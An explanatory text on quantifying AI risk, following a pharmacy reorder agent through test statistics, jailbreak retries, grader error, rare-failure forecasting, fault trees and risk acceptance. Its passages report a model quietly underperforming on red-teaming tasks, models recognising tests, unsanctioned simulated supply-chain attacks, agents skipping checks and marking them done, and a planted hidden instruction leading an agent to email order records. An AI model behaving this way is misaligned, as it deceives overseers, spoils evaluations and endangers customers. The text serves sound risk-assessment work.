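If 1,000 tests produce no dangerous mistakes, the 95% upper bound on the mistake rate is about 0.3%, because a clean result would have been less than 5% likely at any higher rate. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. For a pharmacy agent that handles 100,000 conversations a month, a 0.3% rate means 300 dangerous mistakes. The agent may make far fewer, or none, but 1,000 clean tests can't rule out 300. To lower the bound to ten a month, the pharmacy would need about 30,000 tests without a dangerous mistake.

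A test of this size can easily overlook a real problem, as the missed health warnings show. The agent misses 42 warnings a month in English and Spanish together, or 0.042% of all conversations. A set of 1,000 representative tests would have about a two-in-three chance of containing none of these misses. Only about 30 of the tests would be reorders in Spanish, and even if the agent passed all 30, the upper bound on the miss rate for that group would be nearly 10%.

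A better test would collect Spanish conversations in which the customer mentions a change in health. The agent misses 10% of these warnings, so a few hundred of them would make the problem obvious. The pharmacy could then multiply the measured miss rate by the number of such warnings it receives each month to estimate how many the agent misses.

### A hundred attempts

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

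1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

An agent that resists 99% of attacks may give little protection against someone who needs only one to succeed, such as a blackmailer who wants a particular customer's order record.

The calculation depends on what the 1% means. The agent might give in to each hostile message 1% of the time, or it might always give in to one message in a hundred and never to the others. Sending the same randomly chosen message 100 times would have a 63% chance of working at least once on the first kind of agent, but only a 1% chance on the second.

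Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave 100 harmful requests to two versions of Meta's 2023 model Llama 2, using 49 settings that changed how much the answers varied. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% at all but the most variable settings. As the answers became more varied, more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one, so a larger share succeeded at least once in 49 attempts. Two systems with the same average success rate can therefore offer very different protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

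Real attempts are also rarely independent. An attacker can learn from each failure, which raises the chance of success. The pharmacy can lower that chance by suspending an account after several suspicious messages. An assessor who uses the 63% figure should check whether the system would allow 100 attempts.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Testers often use a program or a second model as a grader to find failures when there are too many conversations to read. Suppose the agent has 100,000 conversations a month and gives dangerous advice about combining medicines in one out of 10,000, or ten a month. Suppose also that the grader catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations.

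| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice | 10 | 9 |
| Harmless | 99,990 | about 1,000 |

The measured failure rate is about 1%, a hundred times the true rate, and fewer than one in a hundred flagged conversations contains dangerous advice. Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula:

measured rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*),

where *a* is the true rate, TPR is the share of failures that the grader catches and FPR is the share of harmless cases that it flags. If the behaviour is much rarer than the grader's false alarms, the measured rate is almost entirely false alarms.

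A statistician could solve the formula for the true rate, but would need to know the FPR very precisely. If it were 1.1% instead of 1%, there would be another 100 false alarms, ten times the number of real failures. It is safer for the pharmacy to have a pharmacist read the 1,000 or so flagged conversations. She would still not see the failures the grader missed, so the team should also test the grader on conversations known to contain bad advice. Missed failures also weaken a clean result. If the grader catches only half of all failures, 1,000 tests without a flag leave an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate.

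### Why success rates are hard to compare

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing attack success rates, as a company might do to choose between two models, is often unsound. The two rates have to describe comparable things, and each has to be a valid measurement. They find that red-team studies make mistakes similar to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, which medical researchers would not do.

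In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a new attack on Llama 2 had a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for an established one. The researchers generated 392 answers to each request with the new attack and judged the one that looked most harmful, but they judged only a single answer with the established attack. If each answer had only a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful 98% of the time. The new attack may be better, but these success rates are not enough to establish that.

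Repeating a plain request can work almost as well as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 each of 160 plain requests up to 50 times, at a setting that made its answers vary widely, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Another study tested 17 attack methods on the same model with the same requests, and the best method had an 88% success rate. The two studies used different graders, so the five-point gap is approximate.

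Some of those 160 requests were not harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's rules in one case, be borderline in seven and clearly be allowed in two. The original study had reported a success rate above 80% in this category as evidence that OpenAI's models were failing to follow the company's policy.

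Two equally safe systems can get different scores even when the requests and the grader are the same. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems fail half the time, and the grader judges 80% of each system's answers correctly. It catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe answers. For the second system, those figures are 90% and 30%. The measured failure rate is therefore 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. A similar problem arose in practice when graders repeatedly mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe habits for harmful behaviour. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the grader's accuracy separately for each system.

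Testers have published several rates for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, that measure different things:

- OpenAI reports that the model refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.
- The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the model simulated cybersecurity tests to complete. It carried out attacks on software supply chains in 29.2% of the simulations, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. Nobody had authorised these attacks.
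- Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges in a hacking test, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none at the highest level.

OpenAI measured what the model refuses to do for users, AISI measured what it does unasked, and Irregular measured what it can do when told to attack. None of these results gives the probability that the model will cause harm in a given month. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the institute switched off the classifiers designed to block such actions to see what the model would attempt without them. Comparisons within one test are more useful. If OpenAI used the same requests and its grader was equally accurate for both models, the rise from 59% to 91.5% is a real improvement in refusals.

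### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

Ordinary testing will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations unless the tester runs about that many. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate how likely such failures are from a smaller sample.

An ordinary test runs each message once and records a pass or a fail. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability that each message will produce the behaviour being tested for, for example by running it hundreds of times. For most messages, this probability is close to zero. Much of the danger comes from a few messages with higher probabilities, and a larger sample of messages is likely to include some with even higher ones.

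Suppose one in *n* messages has a probability of at least *Q*(*n*) of producing the unwanted output. The method assumes that, for large *n*, −log(−log *Q*(*n*)) plotted against log *n* is a straight line. This assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies record highs and lows. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the sample and extend it to larger *n*.

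Suppose the pharmacy collects 1,000 old reorder requests and runs each one hundreds of times. A simplified version of the calculation, with a line through just two points, gives these results:

| Worst one request in | Chance that the agent skips the health question | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 5% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 14% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 28% | Forecast |

The agent handles 100,000 reorders in a little over three months. In that period, the pharmacy should therefore expect to receive a request with more than a 25% chance of making the agent skip the question, although no request in the test had more than a 5% chance.

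Jones and colleagues tried the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They forecast the worst of 90,000 requests based on a sample of 900, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. An underestimate can lead a developer to release an unsafe system. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

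With a margin of a factor of ten in either direction, a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%, but it is still more informative than a clean test that leaves the worst case unknown. The larger weakness is the assumption that future messages will resemble the test messages. If a new weight-loss tablet changes what customers ask about, the forecast may no longer apply. The method also does not account for attackers who adapt, such as a coupon publisher who keeps rewriting the hidden instruction. The researchers studied increases in scale of up to a thousandfold, so forecasts beyond that range are less certain. They also suggest using the method to monitor live systems, updating the forecast as real messages arrive.

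### A hacking test with the safeguards off

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for testing attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 attempts, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

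This is strong evidence of capability, because security specialists had reviewed the network's design and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. Twelve successes in twelve attempts put the success rate above 78% with 95% confidence. In April, the first model to complete an easier AISI range succeeded in 3 of its 10 attempts, which gives a 95% interval from about 7% to 65%. But the 78% figure applies only to further runs on the same network. Because the test used only one network, it gives much less information about how often the model would defeat a different one.

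The test conditions also favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards and states that the results do not reflect performance with those safeguards on. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had already acknowledged that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. The exercise therefore could not show whether anyone would have noticed and stopped the attack, which is what an IT red team would ask.

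Testing without safeguards is useful because a developer needs to know what its model could do if the safeguards failed to decide how strong to make them. The pharmacy, however, needs to know how likely criminals are to steal its order records.

Its analyst previously estimated four attempts a year with a 25% chance of success. Replacing the 25% with 100% because of the AISI result would assume that every criminal has an unrestricted copy of the model and that the pharmacy has no defenders. Suppose instead that one attacker in ten has such a model and succeeds 80% of the time, while the others still succeed 25% of the time. The overall success rate is then

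0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.25 ≈ 31%.

The range provides neither of the new inputs, so the analyst would have to estimate how many attackers have access to such a model and how well it performs against a defended network. The number of attempts might also rise, since the quickest successful run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

Reports of real attacks are better evidence about the number of attempts. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers used widely available tools and exploited familiar weaknesses. This gives the pharmacy a reason to raise the estimate of four attempts a year and to fix its password-only login, whether or not criminals can use GPT-6.2 Astra.

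NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". This is a fair conclusion from the range result, which gives the pharmacy good reason to reconsider its estimate but is not enough to determine the new one. Jackson and colleagues similarly treat red-team exercises as one kind of evidence for updating a risk estimate, along with capability benchmarks and observed incidents.

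### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in real use. But a model may respond differently if it detects signs that a conversation is artificial, such as an invented customer name or an unusually neat dilemma.

Suppose the pharmacy's agent recognises 90% of its tests and makes no mistakes in those. Then only 100 of 1,000 clean tests are informative, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 3%, or 3,000 conversations a month. The pharmacy would not know how many tests the agent recognised, so it would still report 0.3%. Running more tests of the same kind would lower the reported bound without making it more accurate.

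A model that recognises a test may behave better, but it might also take risks it would otherwise avoid because it believes nothing is real. AISI's figure of 29.2% could therefore be too high or too low as a guide to what GPT-6 Astra would do outside a simulation. A model can also mistake reality for a test, as in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents.

*OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the model quietly underperforming on safety research tasks such as red teaming, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. A poor result may therefore not reflect a model's full ability, although this finding does not prove that the model recognised a test. When a team uses one model to attack another, an attacking model that holds back will find fewer failures, and the system under test will look safer than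 it is.

The pharmacy can make its tests harder for the agent to recognise by replaying real customer messages, with the names changed, through the same tools and screens that the live agent uses. After launch, it can compare the test results with the pharmacists' reviews of completed reorders. If the agent skipped the health question in 0.2% of tests but skips it in 2% of live reorders, the team should use the live figure and find out why the test figure was lower.

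## Probabilities for harms with little or no history

Tests can show how often the pharmacy's agent gives dangerous advice, but not how often that advice injures someone. The agent is new, so the pharmacy has no injuries to count. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the probability of harms that have rarely or never happened. An analyst breaks the harm into a chain of events, estimates the probability of each from the available evidence, and combines the estimates along with their uncertainty. According to Jackson and colleagues, the first large study of this kind was the US *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, which estimated the chance of a catastrophic accident at a nuclear plant. It used fault trees and event trees, two kinds of diagram that analysts still rely on.

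### Fault trees and event trees

To build a fault tree, the analyst starts from the harm and works back to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one of the causes is sufficient, an OR gate joins them instead. For two independent causes with probabilities *p* and *q*, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

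Suppose a pharmacist now reads every reply about combining medicines before the agent sends it. The event at the top of the tree is "a customer acts on dangerous advice". Below it is an AND gate, because the agent must write the advice, the pharmacist must miss it and the customer must follow it. The agent's mistake has an OR gate below it, because the order record may lack a medicine the customer bought elsewhere, or the model may be wrong about the interaction. The tree shows that better records would remove only the first cause, while a better check by the pharmacist would help against both.

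An event tree runs forward from a first event and branches at each point where things could go either way. Here the first event is dangerous advice, which the agent gives in one of 10,000 conversations, or ten a month. The pharmacist misses 10% of it, and customers act on half of what reaches them:

100,000 × 0.0001 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 cases a month.

The 10% needs checking. Suppose it comes from a test in which the pharmacy planted errors among ordinary replies, and most of them were easy to spot. The agent's own mistakes are probably harder, because an unusual combination of medicines or a misleading record can fool a pharmacist too. If all ten mistakes are hard cases and she misses half of them, the result is five times as high:

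| What happens to the ten pieces of advice | She misses 10% | She misses half |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacist stops it | 9 | 5 |
| It reaches a customer, who does not act on it | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| It reaches a customer, who acts on it | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The pharmacy should now expect 30 cases a year instead of six. The multiplication was correct both times, but the first calculation used the wrong probability. The tree should use the chance that the pharmacist misses a mistake *given that this agent has made it*, which can be very different from her overall miss rate.

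### Searching for hazards and rating them in bands

An assessor has to think of a harm before drawing a useful tree for it, so *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) begins with a systematic search for harms. It sorts the characteristics of an AI system and its surroundings into four groups of "aspects": the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects, its affordances (the tools, inputs and settings that let it act) and the areas of life it can affect. The assessor takes one aspect at a time, imagines it at the highest level plausible for the system, holds the others fixed and asks what harm becomes possible.

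This could have warned the pharmacy about handwriting. With "reading images" as the aspect, the team would have asked what an agent that reads images much better could do with the existing reorder tool, and someone might have thought of an old doctor's note. The assessor also considers both harms from incompetence, such as an agent forgetting a drug interaction, and harms from competence, such as an agent talking a hesitant customer into an unnecessary reorder.

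Next, the assessor traces a pathway from the aspect to the harm. In one example from Wisakanto and colleagues, an attacker plants a document in the material that an AI system consults before it answers. The pharmacy's version might look like this, with invented probabilities for one year:

| Part of the pathway | At the pharmacy | Chance, given the rows above |
|---|---|---|
| Source aspect | The agent uses help pages that suppliers can add to | Certain |
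| First hazard | Someone submits a page with a hidden instruction | 20% |
| Intermediate step | The pharmacy's software adds the page to the agent's material | 50% |
| Propagation and final hazard | The agent finds the page during an ordinary question and emails order records to a stranger | 30% |
| Harm | Customers lose their privacy | Follows from the leak |

The product is 3%. The assessor then traces the pathway backward, starting with a stranger who has the order records and asking what must have been in place. One answer is that the agent could send email to outside addresses. Removing that ability would block this pathway and every other one that depends on it, including those nobody has thought of.

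In Wisakanto and colleagues' framework, the assessor chooses a likelihood band, rather than an exact probability, and a severity band. A table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. The severity bands below are measured in deaths, but the framework also has equivalents for money, jobs, the environment and other kinds of damage.

| Chance within the assessment period | Marginal (1+ deaths) | Tragic (20+) | Severe (700+) | Devastating (40,000+) | Extreme (3.5 million+) | Globally catastrophic (500 million+) |
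|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or more | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
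| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

A ninth likelihood band covers probabilities below one in a trillion, which leaves no band for those between one in 100 million and one in a trillion. The money scale also seems to contain a misprint. Its first three levels use $10 million per death. At that rate, "devastating" would start at $400 billion, but the table has $40 billion.

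These bands suit a company assessing the risk of wars and pandemics better than they suit a pharmacy. The lowest severity level starts at one death or $10 million, so a leak that costs $200,000 is too small to rate. Fatal bleeding is severe enough, and one death every five years means an 18% chance of a death in any one year, which gives a risk level of 4. If a new check stops nine in ten bad orders, the chance falls to about 2%, but the level is still 4. The pharmacy would need finer bands to see the improvement.

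When a team has several scenarios for the same group of aspects, the framework reports the highest level, so that milder scenarios don't dilute a serious one. This precaution is sensible, but it makes comparisons harder, because searching longer for scenarios can only raise the reported level or leave it unchanged. A thorough assessment may therefore make a system look worse than a hasty assessment would.

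### From benchmark scores to expected losses

Researchers at the organisation SaferAI aim for more exact numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. In cybersecurity this gave 560 combinations, which the team narrowed down by asking which were realistic and common.
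2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate all of these for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, using past incidents and expert review.
4. Choose an indicator of what an AI model can do. The team uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each estimate would change if attackers had a model that could reliably solve tasks up to a certain difficulty.
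6. Combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation, as in FAIR, to get a range of yearly losses.

Small improvements at several points can add up to a large one. Here is an invented example of ransomware attacks on small companies:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of getting in | 20% | 25% |
| Chance of then reaching the important files | 50% | 64% |
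| Chance of then locking them | 50% | 50% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| **Expected damage a year** | **$10 million** | **$36 million** |

No single row rises by more than half, but the total is 3.6 times as high. A benchmark score would not show this increase, because it measures only the AI, not how many criminals use it or how often they try.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such models. One covers ransomware attacks on small enterprises in sectors such as finance and healthcare, so it would apply to the pharmacy. The attackers get in through public-facing software, then lock the company's data and threaten to publish it. The researchers asked 43 cybersecurity experts to help with this model, and nine agreed.

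The model has ten factors, and each expert estimated every factor at five levels of AI capability, which makes 50 estimates. For each one, the expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two limits. The experts worked alone first, then discussed their differences in an online workshop and estimated again. To save effort, the team did not estimate AI's effect on any step that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without it.

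The experts' answers show how uncertain the inputs are. Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they disagreed most about quantities for the most capable AI. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline without it, which suggests the expert had overlooked the baseline. The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they should if they recognise that they might be wrong. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38.

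Because experts are scarce, the team also had the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented specialists. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and these gaps compounded, so the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger, in some cases more than ten times as large. Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth. A reader who saw the range of losses from only one group's simulation would not know that the two disagree.

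In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. Those estimates are now out of date because models have since broken into AISI's hardest test network. Murray and colleagues also ran the scenarios for an AI that can solve every task in their benchmarks and found significantly higher risks. Those results are probably a better starting point today, but the researchers call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

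### Testing whether a threshold is crossed

A company or regulator may only need to know how likely it is that a risk exceeds some limit, rather than an estimate of total losses. Jackson and Raman proposed a method for estimating this likelihood for AI-enabled cyberattacks, which Jackson and colleagues later summarised. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each uncertain fact to the facts that depend on it. Each fact has a table of its probabilities for every combination of the facts that point to it. Defences appear separately in the diagram, so an analyst can see how adding one changes the result.

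The pharmacist's check makes a small example. An arrow runs from "this is a hard case" to "the agent makes a mistake" and another to "the pharmacist misses it". If she misses half of the hard mistakes and 10% of the easy ones, the number of customers who act on dangerous advice each month is

0.5 + 2*h*,

where *h* is the share of the agent's ten mistakes that are hard. The two results from the event tree, 0.5 and 2.5, are the extremes at which none or all of them are hard.

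Suppose the pharmacy sets a limit of one case a month but does not know *h*. Its analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that *h* is 0.1, a 50% chance that it is 0.6 and a 20% chance that it is 1. These values would give 0.7, 1.7 and 2.5 cases a month, so there is a 70% chance that the risk is over the limit. The pharmacy then examines five of the agent's past mistakes and finds that two were hard and three were easy. This result rules out *h* = 1 and is about three times as likely if *h* is 0.6 as if it is 0.1. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the chance of being over the limit rises to 84%.

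Larger networks quickly become hard to build. A fact that depends on ten yes-or-no facts needs probabilities for all 1,024 combinations of those facts, and experts would have to supply most of these probabilities. A standard network also cannot contain loops. If criminals change their methods after the pharmacy improves its login, and the pharmacy responds again, the analyst has to build a more complicated model or redo the old one regularly.

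### When one failure makes the next more likely

The simplest way to avoid those tables is to treat the events as independent. Jackson and colleagues write that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Five factors have ten pairs that might be related, and ten factors have 45.

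Jackson and colleagues point out that failures can also cascade between AI agents, which tests of isolated capabilities do not capture. For example, an agent might start skipping its own checks after seeing another agent get credit for work it did not do.

Suppose the pharmacy divides each reorder among three agents. The first asks the health question, the second checks the order record, and the third confirms that both steps are complete. When tested alone, each agent skips its step but marks it as done 2% of the time. The pharmacy handles 30,000 reorders a month, and an order is dangerous to ship if all three agents skip their steps.

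| | Chance that all three cheat | Orders affected |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0008% | About 3 a year |
| Each cheat raises the next agent's rate to 40% | 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.32% | About 96 a month |

The second result is 400 times the first, although every agent would have passed the same individual test. The 40% is invented, but the pharmacy can measure the real rate by running the three agents together on a few thousand old requests and counting how often the second agent cheats after the first has.

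Murray and colleagues ask experts for the chance of each step of an attack given that the previous one succeeded, and all the estimates depend on the same benchmark scores. This partly accounts for the dependence between steps, provided the experts can really imagine an attacker who has already got that far. The models still leave out other links. For example, they estimate the number of attackers separately from the chance of success, although more criminals will probably attempt attacks that become more likely to succeed.

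The most important shared cause may be the test. If an AI model holds back during a benchmark, or the testers fail to bring out its full ability, every estimate based on the score will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would matter more than any other factor in a risk model that included it. Asking more experts would not correct the error, because they would start from the same misleading score.

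### Are the numbers worth having?

A strong objection to these methods is that nobody has a list of most of the ways a general-purpose AI system might fail, as engineers can have for a reactor with a known design. The scenarios in a risk model are therefore a sample, and participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' report thought many current methods give only a lower bound on the total risk. A systematic search like Wisakanto and colleagues' should raise that bound, but it cannot show that nothing is missing. This matters most when someone uses the total to argue that a system is safe.

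The data are also poor. Benchmarks show that a capability exists, not how often people will use it to do harm. Incident reports seldom record what the AI contributed. Experts estimate what is missing, but they have seen the same benchmarks and reports. Adding detail to a risk model can make its result less reliable, because each new step needs another estimate and the result may depend heavily on the weakest one.

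Defenders reply that people who refuse to use numbers still make decisions, and their assumptions are harder to see. If the pharmacy's managers think that a pharmacist's check makes the advice "safe enough", nobody can tell whether they have 10% or 50% in mind. Writing down the 10% lets a pharmacist object to it. Murray and colleagues tested whether a reviewer would object to bad estimates by giving a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had deliberately falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This shows that review can catch bad estimates, but the test involved only one expert and deliberate errors, and it does not show that the other nine estimates were right.

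False precision is easier to avoid, because an analyst can give a range or a band, as all three approaches allow. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, by Touzet and others, accepts that precise numbers are not always feasible or appropriate and points to the UK's National Risk Register, which uses a risk matrix to compare threats ranging from pandemics to cyberattacks. But a range can also be too narrow. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges cover the experts' uncertainty about the average, not the full spread of outcomes. Their ranges probably underestimate the risk where a few rare disasters cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling those disasters separately.

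The lack of validation is the hardest objection to answer. Insurers can check a flood model against past floods, but the AI catastrophes in these models have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Some predictions can still be checked before a catastrophe. If a model forecasts ten times as much damage from cyberattacks and the damage barely changes, its builders have to explain why. Researchers can also test single steps in a model, for example by measuring how much an AI helps novices with a hacking task.

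The pharmacy is in a much better position because it can disguise a hundred of the agent's real past mistakes as new replies, mix them into the pharmacist's work and count how many she misses, as long as none can reach a customer. That would largely settle whether the figure is nearer 10% or 50%.

Supporters also argue that a model can be wrong about the total and still rank safeguards correctly. Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement between models about which measure works best may matter more than the accuracy of their totals. This is often true, but dependence between failures can reverse a ranking as well. Suppose the pharmacy can afford either further training that halves the agent's mistakes or a second pharmacist who checks the first one's work:

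| | No change | Further training | Second pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pharmacist independently misses 10% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| All the mistakes are hard: the first misses 50%, and the second misses 80% of those | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.0 |

The second pharmacist is clearly the better choice under the first set of assumptions, but the training is under the second. The analyst should therefore compare safeguards under each plausible set of assumptions and trust the ranking only if it stays the same.

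### What 22 experts could not settle

The workshop brought together 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The report is a useful guide to the field's disagreements but not an independent assessment of them, because Jackson, Murray and Wisakanto co-wrote it and each helped develop one of the three approaches.

The participants broadly agreed that benchmarks alone are not enough and that testers should design them around particular scenarios. They also expected the field to need several models. A model for ranking safeguards has to represent how each safeguard works, while one for testing a limit has to be most reliable near that limit. People can have more confidence in a result when models with different assumptions give similar answers, and any differences show which assumption to investigate. Climate scientists and weather forecasters already combine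 models in this way.

The participants disagreed, however, about how to build the models, including which risks call for fault trees, event trees or Bayesian networks. Some wanted detailed chains of events, and others doubted that the data could support them. They also disagreed about using AI systems in place of experts. Some saw no other way to get thousands of estimates, but others worried about the lack of evidence that the estimates are accurate. Asking an AI model how dangerous AI models are is also circular, especially if the model might have learned to give reassuring answers.

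They also could not agree on how much validation a model needs before anyone relies on it, or on how often to update it. They generally agreed that new evidence, and not only a fixed schedule, should prompt an update. Jackson and colleagues recommend listing every assumption, the evidence for it, and the team's confidence in it. On the pharmacy's list, the entry for the pharmacist's check might read "misses 10% of errors, based on a test with planted errors that were mostly easy to catch; review if the model changes or if a customer reports bad advice that the pharmacist approved".

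## When a risk counts as acceptable, and who decides

The pharmacy's team estimates the risk from the agent at two customers a year in hospital with internal bleeding and about one death every five years. Someone has to decide whether the agent may run at that level of risk, and the decision depends on how much harm people will accept and who gets a say.

### Appetite, tolerable risk and ALARP

Risk appetite is the amount and type of risk an organisation is willing to take to pursue its goals. The pharmacy's board can set its risk appetite by itself. For example, it might accept $50,000 a year in wrongful refunds because checking every refund would cost more.

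ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. Because the level depends on society's values, a board cannot make the risk of a fatal bleed more tolerable by increasing its organization's risk appetite.

British safety law also requires companies to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A company must adopt a further safeguard unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. As a rough guide, the UK's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly chance of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public, and a chance below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, a risk is tolerable only if it is ALARP.

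Suppose 5,000 of the pharmacy's customers take a blood thinner. One death every five years gives each of them a 1 in 25,000 chance of dying this way in a year, which is between the two limits. Checking orders against the doctor's list of current medicines would stop nine in ten bad orders. If the check costs $90,000 and prevents 0.18 deaths a year, the pharmacy pays $500,000 for each death it prevents. US agencies typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million when they evaluate safety rules, so the cost is not disproportionate and the pharmacy should pay for the check. The remaining risk of 1 in 250,000 is still above the lower limit, so the team has to consider the next safeguard in the same way.

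Some people's risk can be over the limit even when the average is under it. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 customers write in Spanish, and the deaths are split between the language groups in the same proportion as the missed health warnings, of which 15 in 42 are in Spanish. Before the check, each Spanish-speaking customer then has a 1 in 7,000 chance of dying in a year, and each of the others has a 1 in 35,000 chance. The risk is intolerable for the Spanish-speaking customers, although the average for all 5,000 looks tolerable.

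### When the system's owner accepts the risk

In ordinary IT practice, the system's owner accepts the risk left after treatment. ISO/IEC 27001, the main certifiable standard for information security, requires a "risk owner" to approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk. In US federal agencies, a senior official authorises each system to operate, and NIST expects that official to consider harm to individuals and other organisations as well as to the agency.

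The rule works well when the owner also bears the loss. If a manager decides against a backup for the ordering system and the system breaks down, the pharmacy loses the sales.

The blood thinner is a harder case. Suppose one in ten bleeding injuries leads to a legal claim, and each claim costs the pharmacy $200,000. Two injuries a year then cost it $40,000 on average. The check would save $36,000 of this but cost $90,000, so a manager who counts only the company's losses would accept the risk and skip the check. ALARP would require the check. Both calculations are correct, but the manager's leaves out most of the harm because the patients bear it.

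A customer could accept the risk for herself if the pharmacy explained it and offered her a pharmacist instead. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough. The risk also falls on people who have no dealings with the system and have not agreed to it, such as a child who finds the tablets. Similarly, the Philadelphia police had not agreed to take part in Anthropic's test.

There is still a good case for having the owner sign. The owner knows the system and can change it, a named person is easier to hold responsible than a committee, and the public cannot vote on every reorder tool. But someone other than the owner should set limits on the owner's authority to accept risk. MIL-STD-882E, the military safety standard, requires a representative of the system's users to agree formally before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. The pharmacy's blood-thinner hazard was high before the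 check and serious after it, so the rule would apply both times, and a patients' group could take that role. In Utah, the state set such a limit by deciding which drugs Doctronic's chatbot may not handle.

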